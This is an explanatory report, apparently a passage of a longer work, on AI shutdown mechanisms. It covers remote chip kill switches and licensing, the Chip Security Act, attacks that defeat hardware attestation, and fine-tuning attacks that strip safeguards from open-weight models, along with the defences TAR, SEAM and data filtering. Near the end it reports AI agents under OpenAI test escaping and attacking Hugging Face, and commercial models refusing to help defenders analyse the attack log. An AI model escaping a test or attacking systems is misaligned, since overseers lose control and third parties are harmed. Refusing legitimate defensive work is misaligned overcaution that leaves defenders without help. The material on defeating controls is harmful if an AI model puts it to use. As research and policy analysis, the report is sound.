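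A shutdown mechanism is harder to isolate completely for an AI system than for a refinery. A refinery's safety controllers respond to gauges inside the plant, but an order to stop an AI system will often come from people somewhere else, so the mechanism needs a way to receive it. Staff in the data centre could cut the power by hand after a phone call. They would need a way to identify the caller that does not depend on their company's contact list, since the hackers at Petro Rabigh were able to change the one there.

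Requiring several people to authorise a shutdown works much like voting. For example, three officials might each have a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency and a 1% chance of giving a wrongful order because someone has bribed or impersonated them. If any one of them can order a stop, the chance that too few can be reached is 0.1%, and the chance of a wrongful stop is 3%. If all three must agree, these chances become 27% and 0.0001%. Requiring two gives 2.8% and 0.03%, which seems a reasonable compromise. As with the controllers, these figures assume that the officials fail independently. If all three confirm their orders through the same login system, an intruder who controls it can impersonate them all.

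The best number also depends on how much harm a false stop would do. A company could let any one official stop a research model and require two to restart it, since a false stop would at worst lose some work. If a hospital depends on a model, the company might require two people to stop it, or switch the hospital to another system first.

A test of an AI shutdown mechanism should include stopping a group of real servers and checking that they stay off. The operator can test one group at a time so that customers keep their service. Someone must then withdraw any special permissions the test needed, or the company may repeat Petro Rabigh's mistake with the key. If the mechanism ever operates without an obvious reason, the operator should preserve the contents of memory, which a restart may erase, and look for an intruder before restarting.

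In the fail-safe design that Nitzberg describes, an AI system stops unless a message arrives every minute. If one message in 10,000 were lost at random, a system that stops after a single missing message would stop needlessly about once a week. Waiting for three missing messages in a row would make false stops from random losses negligible, but would mean a delay of about three minutes. Real network failures last longer than one message, though, so an ordinary outage would still stop the system.

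The signal also has to show that someone is still in charge. Trains have long had pedals that apply the brakes when the driver lets go. In 2003, a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, died of a heart attack at the controls, but his body kept the pedal down and the train derailed. Newer systems require the driver to release and press the pedal at intervals. For the same reason, a script that sends "keep running" every minute is poor evidence that anyone is supervising an AI system, because it can keep sending after the operators have lost control.

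### A prize for attackers

In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, TJ Marlin warns that a shutdown button at every major AI company would be "a prize" for anyone who wanted to steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom. Marlin runs Guardrail Technologies, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in the warning. He still supports in principle a legal duty to keep a shutdown mechanism, provided that it has strong authentication and auditing. Triton makes his warning more credible, because its developers worked hard to control a shutdown system.

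An extortionist or a rival company would want to trigger the shutdown button, while someone misusing a model would want the button to fail. Requiring extra approvals hinders the extortionist but gives the person misusing the model more time while officials try to reach one another.

A law that led every company to install the same shutdown mechanism could make attacks easier to repeat. Triton worked only on one controller model with certain versions of its software, so the hackers would have had to adapt it for many other plants. If all AI developers used identical shutdown software, one flaw could expose them all, like a common cause in the reliability calculation. Legislators could instead specify what the mechanism must achieve and how often to test it, and leave the design to each company, though regulators would then have more designs to inspect.

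### Where the comparison with a refinery fails

Pressure and temperature readings give a safety controller clear evidence of danger, and engineers know in advance which valve positions are safe. No comparable gauge exists for an AI system that is quietly misusing its access. Marlin calls detection the real bottleneck, because nobody can stop an attack they have not noticed. He also points out that stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, such as gaining a foothold on someone else's network. Closing a valve does not undo damage either, but a leak is usually easy to locate.

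Manufacturers can estimate a valve's failure rate, λ, from long experience with similar valves, but AI shutdown mechanisms have no comparable record. The arithmetic can still help compare two designs, but a result such as 0.0005 is not a reliable estimate of the probability that an AI shutdown would fail.

Unlike a refinery, software can also be copied, so a company may have to stop a model on a thousand servers at once. If the mechanism on each server had an independent 0.0005 chance of failing, there would be a 39% chance that at least one server kept running. This would hardly matter for an ordinary fault in a chatbot, because staff could find the server and switch it off. It would matter much more for an agent that could use the remaining server to copy itself elsewhere. Even a perfect mechanism at the original company would not stop open-weight or foreign copies, which Marlin notes are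 beyond the reach of any US order.

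## AI chips that can be disabled remotely

Some researchers and officials want AI chips to have a shutdown mechanism that a government or manufacturer could use after the chip is sold. The chip's owner would not control it, unlike the shutdown system at Petro Rabigh, which belonged to the plant's owner. No AI chip on the market is publicly known to have such a mechanism. But the idea caused an international dispute in the summer of 2025, when China's internet regulator questioned the American company Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, about hidden controls in its products.

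### The dispute over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers and kept its performance low enough to satisfy American export limits. The US government blocked sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in it. The regulator cited claims by American experts that someone could track users through the chips or disable the chips remotely, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The regulator published no technical evidence that either was possible with the H20.

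American policy had made the suspicion easy to believe. In May, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require manufacturers to add location checks to exported AI chips. In August, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts. But those devices were not part of the chips' circuits, and the bill suggests, if anything, that the chips did not already have location checks.

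Nvidia replied within a week, in English and Chinese, with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that its chips contain any of these and argues that they never should. It calls a built-in kill switch a single point of failure and a gift to hackers, and points out that hospitals and air-traffic systems use Nvidia chips. Most proposals, however, cover only the powerful data-centre chips that the United States already restricts, which weakens this last argument.

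Nvidia's example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, which encrypted phone calls but let the US government recover the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and few people bought it. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The example therefore supports another objection at least as well, that owners will find ways round a control they don't want.

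### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Act targets smuggling. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET about his team's study of location checks. Chipmakers would have to track where their advanced chips are and notify the government if they suspected that prohibited users had them (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Companies could choose between physical inspections and software, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the bill.

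The leading software method for locating a chip measures how quickly it replies. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply reaches a server in Singapore after four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

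Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that owners could route the signals through other machines. That would work against a check that relies on internet addresses, but in a timed check the detour only adds delay, unless the machine in the middle can sign replies with the chip's own key. Hoefer argues more convincingly that a record of every chip's location would attract attackers, and that knowing a chip is in Singapore doesn't reveal whether a Chinese company is renting it.

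Feldgoise and his colleagues compared five kinds of location check and found that only physical inspections and timed replies were accurate, secure, repeatable and verifiable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. This finding depends on their assumptions about smugglers, who are hard to observe. Feldgoise says that timed replies have serious limitations and that inspections would still be useful for following up a suspicious result.

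A location check cannot stop a chip. The bill also has a clause that prevents anyone from reading the bill as a requirement for mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (limiting what a chip does outside a permitted area). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes this clause in *The Chip Security Act* and claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law. The bill orders the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, so Chinese buyers have some reason to doubt that location checks will be the last step.

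The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and the Senate added a version to its annual defence bill. Support grew in November after reports about Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to put the Act in the final defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century. The R Street Institute complains in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that adding the bill to the defence package has limited debate on it.

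### Nvidia's own location software

In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that reports the condition and location of its chips, and let customers decide whether to install it. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips in person after delivery. At the time of the announcement, the software covered more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for refusing to use it.

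This is barely compatible with Nvidia's position in 2025, when the company defended software that works with the user's knowledge and consent and contrasted it with controls built into hardware. Neoclouds still know about the software, but they now have to consent to it to do business with Nvidia. Nvidia has not announced any way to stop a chip that reports the wrong location or stops reporting.

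### Offline licensing

A chip that someone else can stop needs a different mechanism. The most developed proposal is offline licensing, which Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND examined in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). The chip works only while it has an unspent allowance of computation, and only a licensing authority, which might be a regulator or the manufacturer, can issue more. In outline:

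1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number and stores the authority's public key in it, where the owner cannot change it.
2. When the owner wants a licence, the chip produces a new random number, and the owner sends this to the authority with the chip's identity.
3. If the authority agrees, it writes a licence for that chip, containing the random number and an amount of computation, and signs it with its private key.
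4. The chip checks the signature, the identity and the random number, and adds the amount to a counter. Because of the random number, the owner can't use the same licence twice.
5. The chip subtracts from the counter as it calculates. At zero it stops, or slows down so much that it is useless for AI.

The method is "offline" because the chip never needs an internet connection. The owner can carry the request and the licence on a memory stick.

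A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would use up a licence for 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days at full speed, or in 75 days if it were busy only 40% of the time. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips would hold licences for 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so if the authority changed its mind the day after issuing the licences, the owner could still use that much computation to train a model.

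The authority could issue smaller licences, each covering the 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations that a chip performs in an hour at full speed. The data centre would then need up to 240,000 licences a day, which a single server can sign in minutes. But if the connection to the authority failed for more than an hour, a busy data centre would stop.

Counting operations works better against training than against an agent that someone wants to stop quickly. A chip that is busy 1% of the time could run for eight years on a 30-day licence. To prevent this, the chip could instead count the ticks of its internal clock, which runs whenever the chip is on, even when idle.

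James Petrie argued in a 2024 paper on offline licensing that manufacturers could add a basic version without new hardware, by updating a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. According to public documentation, Nvidia's H100 already had the security features his design needs. If he is right, Nvidia could add a kill switch later, so its statement that its chips have none may not reassure a foreign government, even if it is true. But the owner would have to install the update, and a suspicious owner could refuse.

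### Licences compared with an off signal

The alternative is a chip that runs until it receives a signed order to stop. The two designs behave differently when the owner blocks messages or something goes wrong at the authority.

| Event | Chip that needs licences | Chip that runs until told to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The owner blocks all messages | Stops when its allowance runs out | Keeps running |
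| The authority's servers fail | Stops when its allowance runs out | Keeps running |
| A thief copies the signing key | The thief can keep chips running | The thief can stop chips |
| The authority loses its only signing key | Every chip eventually stops | Nobody can order a chip to stop |

A stolen key would allow a mass shutdown only in the second design, although critics often treat the two dangers as the same. With licensing, a stolen key would let smugglers license their own chips, which would defeat the control without turning anything off. To disable a country's chips, an enemy would have to destroy the key or stop the authority from issuing licences until existing ones expired. A design that combined licences with an emergency stop order would have both weaknesses. So would one that used the same key to approve firmware, because a thief could then install software that bypassed the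 licensing control or shut chips down.

A larger allowance gives defenders more time to respond to an attack, but it also delays a lawful shutdown. If owners of the chips in the example renew their 30-day licences when ten days remain, an attack that prevents the authority from issuing licences for three days won't stop any chips. But a chip that has just been renewed could run at full speed for up to 40 days after the authority decides to stop it. With hourly licences, either the authority or an attacker who blocks renewals could stop the chips in about an hour. No licence length avoids this trade-off, although an authority could give long licences to a hospital and short ones to a company training a very large model.

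### Checking what a chip is running

Licensing fails if the owner can replace the firmware that does the counting. Attestation, the signed report of a machine's software mentioned earlier, lets someone far away check for this. The details vary between manufacturers, but the usual sequence is:

1. When the machine starts, a small program permanently fixed in the hardware calculates the hash of the first piece of changeable software and records it.
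2. That piece hashes the next one before running it, and so on. The hardware combines each new hash with the existing record and hashes the result, so later software can add to the record but can't erase what is in it.
3. The remote party sends a random number. The hardware signs this number and the record with a private key that is supposed never to leave it.
4. The remote party checks the signature, confirms that the manufacturer vouches for the key, and compares the record with the one that approved software would produce.
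5. If everything matches, the remote party sends a secret that the machine needs, such as a licence or the key to an encrypted file of weights.

A developer can use the last step as a modest shutdown mechanism. If the developer withholds the key for the model's weights, a server cannot load the model after its next restart. A server that has already loaded the model will keep running it until its licence expires or someone cuts the power.

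In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on the hardware that many attestation systems rely on. All three required physical access to the server, to attach a device to its memory. None took expensive laboratory equipment:

- WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered the private key that an Intel server used to sign its reports. The equipment cost less than $1,000.
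- Battering RAM, by a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium, defeated the memory protection of Intel processors and the attestation of AMD ones with a device that cost less than $50. Like WireTap, it worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory.
- TEE.fail, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extended the problem to newer Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory, again for less than $1,000. The researchers used the stolen keys to get round Nvidia's protection too, so that AI programs could run unprotected while appearing to be protected.

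Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these features to resist physical attacks. That is defensible when the feature protects a cloud customer from hackers or other customers, who never touch the server. It is much less satisfactory for export controls, because the person they are meant to restrain has the machine in their own building and years to work on it.

The attacks took keys from the servers' main processors, not from Nvidia's AI chips, so they don't directly break a location check or licence counter built into the AI chip itself. But they suggest that designs for remote control should avoid relying on the rest of the server. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a large smuggling operation would have to fool them on many thousands of chips.

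### Protecting the chip from its owner

That argument depends on how much it costs to bypass the lock on each chip. If a licensed chip sells for $30,000 and bypassing its lock costs $1,000 in labour and parts, an owner with 10,000 chips can unlock them all for $10 million and keep hardware worth $300 million. The lock would then deter few owners who could not buy chips legally. If each bypass costs $20,000 and ruins every third chip, unlocking 10,000 chips costs $200 million and leaves about 6,700 working ones, which is $30,000 per working chip. The owner then saves nothing compared with buying on the open market, though a government that can't buy there might still pay. The worst case for the defenders would be a flaw that lets an owner unlock every chip with the same software.

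Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues propose stronger protection in three 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Their design adds a separate processor that monitors the AI chip and enforces agreed rules, such as a limit on training. A secure enclosure surrounds both, and if its sensors detect someone opening it, the device can erase its keys or disable the chip. Banks already use devices that erase their keys in this way. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it gives off hundreds of watts of heat and exchanges huge amounts of data with neighbouring chips. The enclosure must also distinguish an attack from a clumsy repair, since a false alarm could destroy a very expensive chip.

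*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the paper on licensed chips described earlier, proposes building thousands of separate security blocks into each chip's circuits. Each block would check for a licence independently and disable the circuits around it if it found none. An attacker who disabled one block would gain almost nothing, so the chip would resist physical attack much better than if it relied on a single block. However, a mistake in the blocks' shared design would affect all of them, just as a common cause can make a refinery's voting controllers fail together.

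Neither approach has been publicly shown to survive years of attack by a capable state. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, argues that leading chips already contain many of the necessary features but that manufacturers would have to strengthen them against determined owners. It proposes introducing the mechanisms in stages, which seems sensible because an early version could discourage ordinary smugglers while engineers test a better one.

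### Who should hold the key

Supporters like these controls mainly because stopping a chip would not depend on its operator. A company may not want to switch off a profitable model, and a smuggler won't. With licensing, the authority can stop a chip by not renewing its licence. In response to Nvidia's main objection, CNAS says these controls need no secret monitoring or insecure back door. The design of a licence check can be made public for outsiders to inspect, but the signing key would still be a single point of failure.

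Remote disabling has already worked on stolen machines. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and moved much of it to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely. Few people objected to this. But any farmer who buys the same tractor has to trust that nobody will lock it during a dispute between governments, and a country that runs its hospitals or army on imported AI chips has far more to lose. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman asks whether the rest of the world can accept that risk.

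Some buyers may avoid American chips if they can be disabled remotely. CSIS expects suppliers in countries such as France, Germany and Israel to benefit if customers come to associate American chips with enforcement. China's response to Nvidia's H20 chip is only weak evidence of this. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that China had urged companies to avoid the H20, but China also wanted to promote its own chips, and the Financial Times reported that some Chinese officials had taken offence at remarks by the US commerce secretary. Controls could also increase sales. Kulp and colleagues studied licensing partly as a way to let manufacturers export chips that the rules would otherwise forbid. A Chinese company might prefer a licensed chip to no chip, although Beijing's reaction to the H20 suggests that the Chinese government might not.

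Sharing the authority between governments could reduce the risk of abuse. If the chip accepted a licence signed by either the American or the buyer's government, neither could disable it alone. If it required both signatures, either government could stop it by refusing to sign. The first arrangement suits a hospital in an allied country, but would be useless against a government that wanted to protect its own dangerous project. The flexHEG reports consider similar arrangements for treaties, in which several countries would have to sign any change to the rules that the chips enforce. Such a treaty might be worth more to China than a promise from Nvidia, because China would hold one of the signing keys.

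Even a perfect lock would apply only to new chips, or to older ones whose owners accepted an update. Stopping a chip also leaves the model's weights intact, and an owner who has a copy can move it to unlicensed hardware. A large training run would be hard to move because it needs thousands of chips, but a finished model may need only a few. Licensing would therefore have to cover most of the world's AI chips before it could reliably stop a finished model.

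## Open models built to fail when tampered with

A chip that requires a licence to run cannot stop a trained model whose owner has moved it to other hardware. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because thousands of people may hold a complete copy. Some researchers have therefore tried to build the protection into the weights, so that a model becomes useless if someone retrains it to do harm.

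### Why a developer cannot recall open weights

A company that runs its own model can stop it by shutting down the servers. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without contacting the company again. The company can take down the download page, publish a corrected version, or sue people who break the licence, but none of these changes the copies people have already downloaded.

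An off switch in the accompanying software would not help either, since the holder could delete the code that checks for it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes the same point about access controls and input and output filters, which developers can use only while the model runs on their own machines.

Developers normally train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the model's weights can undo this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an experiment that removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, so OpenAI could at least have shut down the account responsible.

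### Training against a simulated attacker

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed weights that resist harmful fine-tuning. The aim is to leave an attacker no better off than starting from random weights. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved users, but it leaked in 2023, and a later version of the paper cites this as a reason to assume that weights will eventually get out.

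Their method has two levels. At the inner level, a simulated attacker starts from the weights θ and fine-tunes them on harmful data, which gives θ₁ after one step, θ₂ after two, and so on up to θ_K. At the outer level, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

L_good(θ) − (1/K) × [L_harm(θ₁) + … + L_harm(θ_K)]

L is the loss, which measures the model's error. The first term keeps the model good at its permitted task. The minus sign in front of the second term rewards a high error on the harmful task after the attacker has trained the model. Ordinary safety training considers only θ, the weights before the attack, which can look harmless even when a few steps of training would make the model harmful.

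In practice, the developer repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for K steps.
2. Measure how well the copy does the harmful task after each step.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would have gone worse, without losing the permitted ability.
4. Throw away the copy and simulate another attack.

Henderson and colleagues tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify the person's profession, and the "harmful" one was to identify their gender after the researchers had replaced every pronoun with "they". After training that simulated 16 steps of an attack, the model could still identify professions, but a real attacker who could take up to 1,000 steps and try 50 combinations of settings got roughly the same results on gender as with a random model.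 An older method that removed information about gender without simulating an attack gave no protection.

The experiment covered only one tiny model and one pair of tasks. To use the method, a developer must know the harmful task in advance and collect data for it. The term "self-destructing" also overstates the result, because the experiment did not test whether a failed attack ruined the model for other work.

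### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama 3 8B. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), minimises

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

The average covers a range of simulated attacks, each 64 steps long. L_TR is low when the model stays safe after an attack, and L_retain is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λs set the weight of each goal.

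Henderson and colleagues maximised the attacker's error, but that worked badly here because the model learned to resist only the start of an attack. To restrict dangerous knowledge, TAR instead rewards the model for spreading its probability widely over the possible next tokens when given text on a forbidden subject after a simulated attack.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but less sensitive material, where guessing scores 25%. On biosecurity, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before tampering and an average of 35.2% after 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long. With the best of the other methods they tested, the average after attacks rose back to 61.3%.

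The protection made the model worse at answering general-knowledge questions. The biosecurity version's score fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, and the average loss across the biosecurity, chemical and cybersecurity versions was 10.6 percentage points. Few developers would accept that in a product that has to compete with unprotected models. A version meant to preserve refusals resisted tampering much less well. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR resisted some kinds of fine-tuning better than others.

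### SEAM

TAR is designed to make harmful fine-tuning fail. SEAM, a method from Wang and colleagues, is designed to make such fine-tuning ruin the model, so it comes closest to a model that disables itself.

It relies on gradients. Let g_harm be the gradient of the loss for harmful examples and g_good the gradient for ordinary ones. An attacker who takes a small step of size η changes the weights from θ to θ − η × g_harm. The loss on ordinary work then changes by about

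−η × |g_good| × |g_harm| × cos(g_harm, g_good)

where the cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With a positive cosine, harmful training also improves ordinary work. With a negative one, every step towards harm makes ordinary work worse. SEAM therefore minimises

L_unlearn + α × L_refuse + β × cos(g_harm, g_good)

The last term pushes the two gradients in opposite directions. L_refuse trains the model to decline harmful requests. L_unlearn moves the model further from harmful answers, so the attacker has to take more of the damaging steps.

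The same formula suggests why an owner can still fine-tune the model for ordinary purposes. When the cosine is negative, a training step that improves the model's ordinary work also increases its loss on harmful answers, which is not a problem for the owner. This reasoning holds only for small steps, so it needs experimental support.

Wang and colleagues tested five models from the Llama and Qwen families, each with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. They ran the standard attack, which used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 steps, at several intensities. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. "Harmfulness" is a classifier's average score for the model's answers to harmful requests, and "ordinary ability" is the average score on four standard tests.

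| Model and measure | Before attack | After weakest attack | After strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, harmfulness | 5.0% | 47.3% | 79.5% |
| Unprotected, ordinary ability | 51.6% | 51.7% | 50.2% |
| SEAM, harmfulness | 5.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| SEAM, ordinary ability | 50.8% | 47.9% | 26.6% |

After the strongest attack, the protected model produced strings of disconnected words. Gentler attacks lasting 50,000 steps caused the same collapse. The researchers tried to repair a ruined copy with 50 passes through 10,000 examples, but ordinary ability rose only from 24.5% to 25.8% at best.

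The protection lowered Llama 2's ordinary ability by less than one percentage point, but it lowered the newer Llama 3.1 8B's by more than six, from 61.5% to 55.2%. The newer models also resisted attacks less reliably. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ordinary ability stays above 30%. By this definition, one of their attacks compromised Llama 3.2 3B, which ended at 17.5% harmfulness and 40.4% ordinary ability, and another narrowly compromised Llama 3.1 8B. These failures are modest, since the unprotected Llama 3.2 3B scored 26.4% for harmfulness before any attack.

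More seriously, another kind of change to the weights defeated SEAM's safeguards 98% of the time, compared with 99% for the unprotected model. Extra refusal training reduced SEAM's rate to 36%. Wang and colleagues also say nobody has yet shown that SEAM works on very large models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is 200 times the size of the largest model they tested.

### How the defences did in other people's tests

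In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, using the models their developers had released. Repeating the tests, or changing them slightly, gave very different results. Before tampering, the TAR model scored about 25% on biosecurity. Three attacks that TAR's developers had reported as failing or only partly succeeding each raised the score above 60% in at least one of five runs.

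The original results fell within the range of the repeated ones, so TAR's developers had not misreported them, but they had run too few tests to support a claim about security. If an attack works 40% of the time, a single test will miss the problem 60% of the time, but an attacker who tries five times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Averaging results across attack methods can mislead in a similar way, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

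Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original tests had missed. A newer version of the TAR model was oversensitive to harmless biology questions and did worse on a wider range of ordinary tasks. They recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence should resist, as makers of safes do. One standard rating means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The version of the TAR paper they examined claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, whereas the version described above claims only hundreds.

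According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers find that the best withstand several hundred. *TamperBench* provides a shared set of tests and uses them to compare 21 open-weight models under nine attacks.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also argues that defences of this kind are easy to attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, whose tests include a small Llama model with a self-destructive defence, questions whether resistance to fine-tuning is enough, because users may not need to change the weights. This is a bigger problem for a self-destructing model than a low step count is, because such a model collapses only when someone retrains it.

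### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the original training data, so that an attacker has to supply the knowledge instead of uncovering it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

Their software first looked for documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version removed all of these documents, about 8% of the main training documents. In another version, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

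The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with defences added after their initial training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The number of steps is a poor way to compare *Deep Ignorance* with SEAM, because a step can contain any amount of data. The standard attack on SEAM used 1,000 question-and-answer pairs in total, while the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens, an average of 30,000 per step. Even that is only about 1/1,800 of the original training text. An attacker with much more data and computing power could probably teach the model what it had missed.

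A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt or found through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the defences they tested, alone or together, stopped an attack that combined supplying such information with fine-tuning. Developers have to filter the data before training, so the method can't protect models already released. Filtering is also better suited to specialised knowledge than to behaviour such as writing abuse or scams, which a model can probably learn from ordinary text.

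### Whether tampering becomes costlier

The evidence that developers can make tampering harder is fairly good for filtering and mixed for TAR and SEAM. The added cost to an attacker may still be small. If 50 steps of fine-tuning cost 20 cents, 5,000 steps of the same size cost $20. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable data and settings may cost an attacker more than the computing.

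The first successful attacker can also publish the altered weights for others to download. Henderson and colleagues point out that an attacker can switch to an equally capable open model that has no such protection. A defence on one model therefore achieves little unless other developers adopt it too.

Making tampering harder would still discourage casual misuse. Qi and colleagues add that a limited defence could help well-meaning users, who sometimes remove a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless data. Developers could at least measure how much protection their models have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

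### Whether tampering can disable the model

SEAM provides some evidence for the stronger claim, that tampering can disable a model. But the tampering ruins only the attacker's copy, so the attacker can reload the original file and try other settings. If each attempt costs $20 and has a 5% chance of success, the attacker would spend $400 on average to succeed.

Self-destruction deters tampering, but it cannot serve as a shutdown mechanism because it depends on what a holder does with the model. The developer cannot trigger it to carry out a court order or stop an agent that is causing damage. A criminal who uses the model as published, or an agent that runs without changing its own weights, will never set it off.

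The protection could also be triggered by legitimate training. Wang and colleagues found that protected models learned mathematics, medicine and law about as well as unprotected ones, and that training on 2,000 sensitive but harmless questions did no damage. These results are reassuring for most owners, but they are weaker evidence for a company that has to train a model on thousands of real threats or examples of abuse so that it can recognise them. If those examples produced gradients like an attacker's, a legitimate update could ruin the model.

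A vandal who can edit the weight file can already ruin an ordinary model by changing a few well-chosen bits. Self-destructing models add a risk from people who can only contribute training data, such as customers of a company that regularly fine-tunes its model on their conversations. These people might be able to trigger a collapse by sending enough harmful text. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the model kept its ordinary ability when a fifth of the training examples were harmful, so a few bad messages would probably not be enough. The owner should still keep the original weights and test every update before deploying it.

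Making the collapse easier to trigger would stop more attackers but also ruin more legitimate updates. The developer of an open model has to decide how easily it triggers before release, and cannot correct a mistake in copies that other people already hold.

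## The OpenAI incident of July 2026 and the AI Kill Switch Act

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can stop it at any time, if someone notices a reason to. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left the test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts shared models. OpenAI did not find out until nine days after the attack began. Three days later, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models and would let the US government order them to do so.

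### Stopping the agents

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face ended it without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, its staff fixed the flaws that let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says this work took two days from detection. These measures shut the agents out of Hugging Face, but OpenAI's tests continued.

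Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI in the company's defence to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but the first commercial models they tried refused because the log was full of real attack commands. They instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own servers. If a government ordered the shutdown of a widely used commercial model during an attack, every defender relying on it could face the same difficulty.

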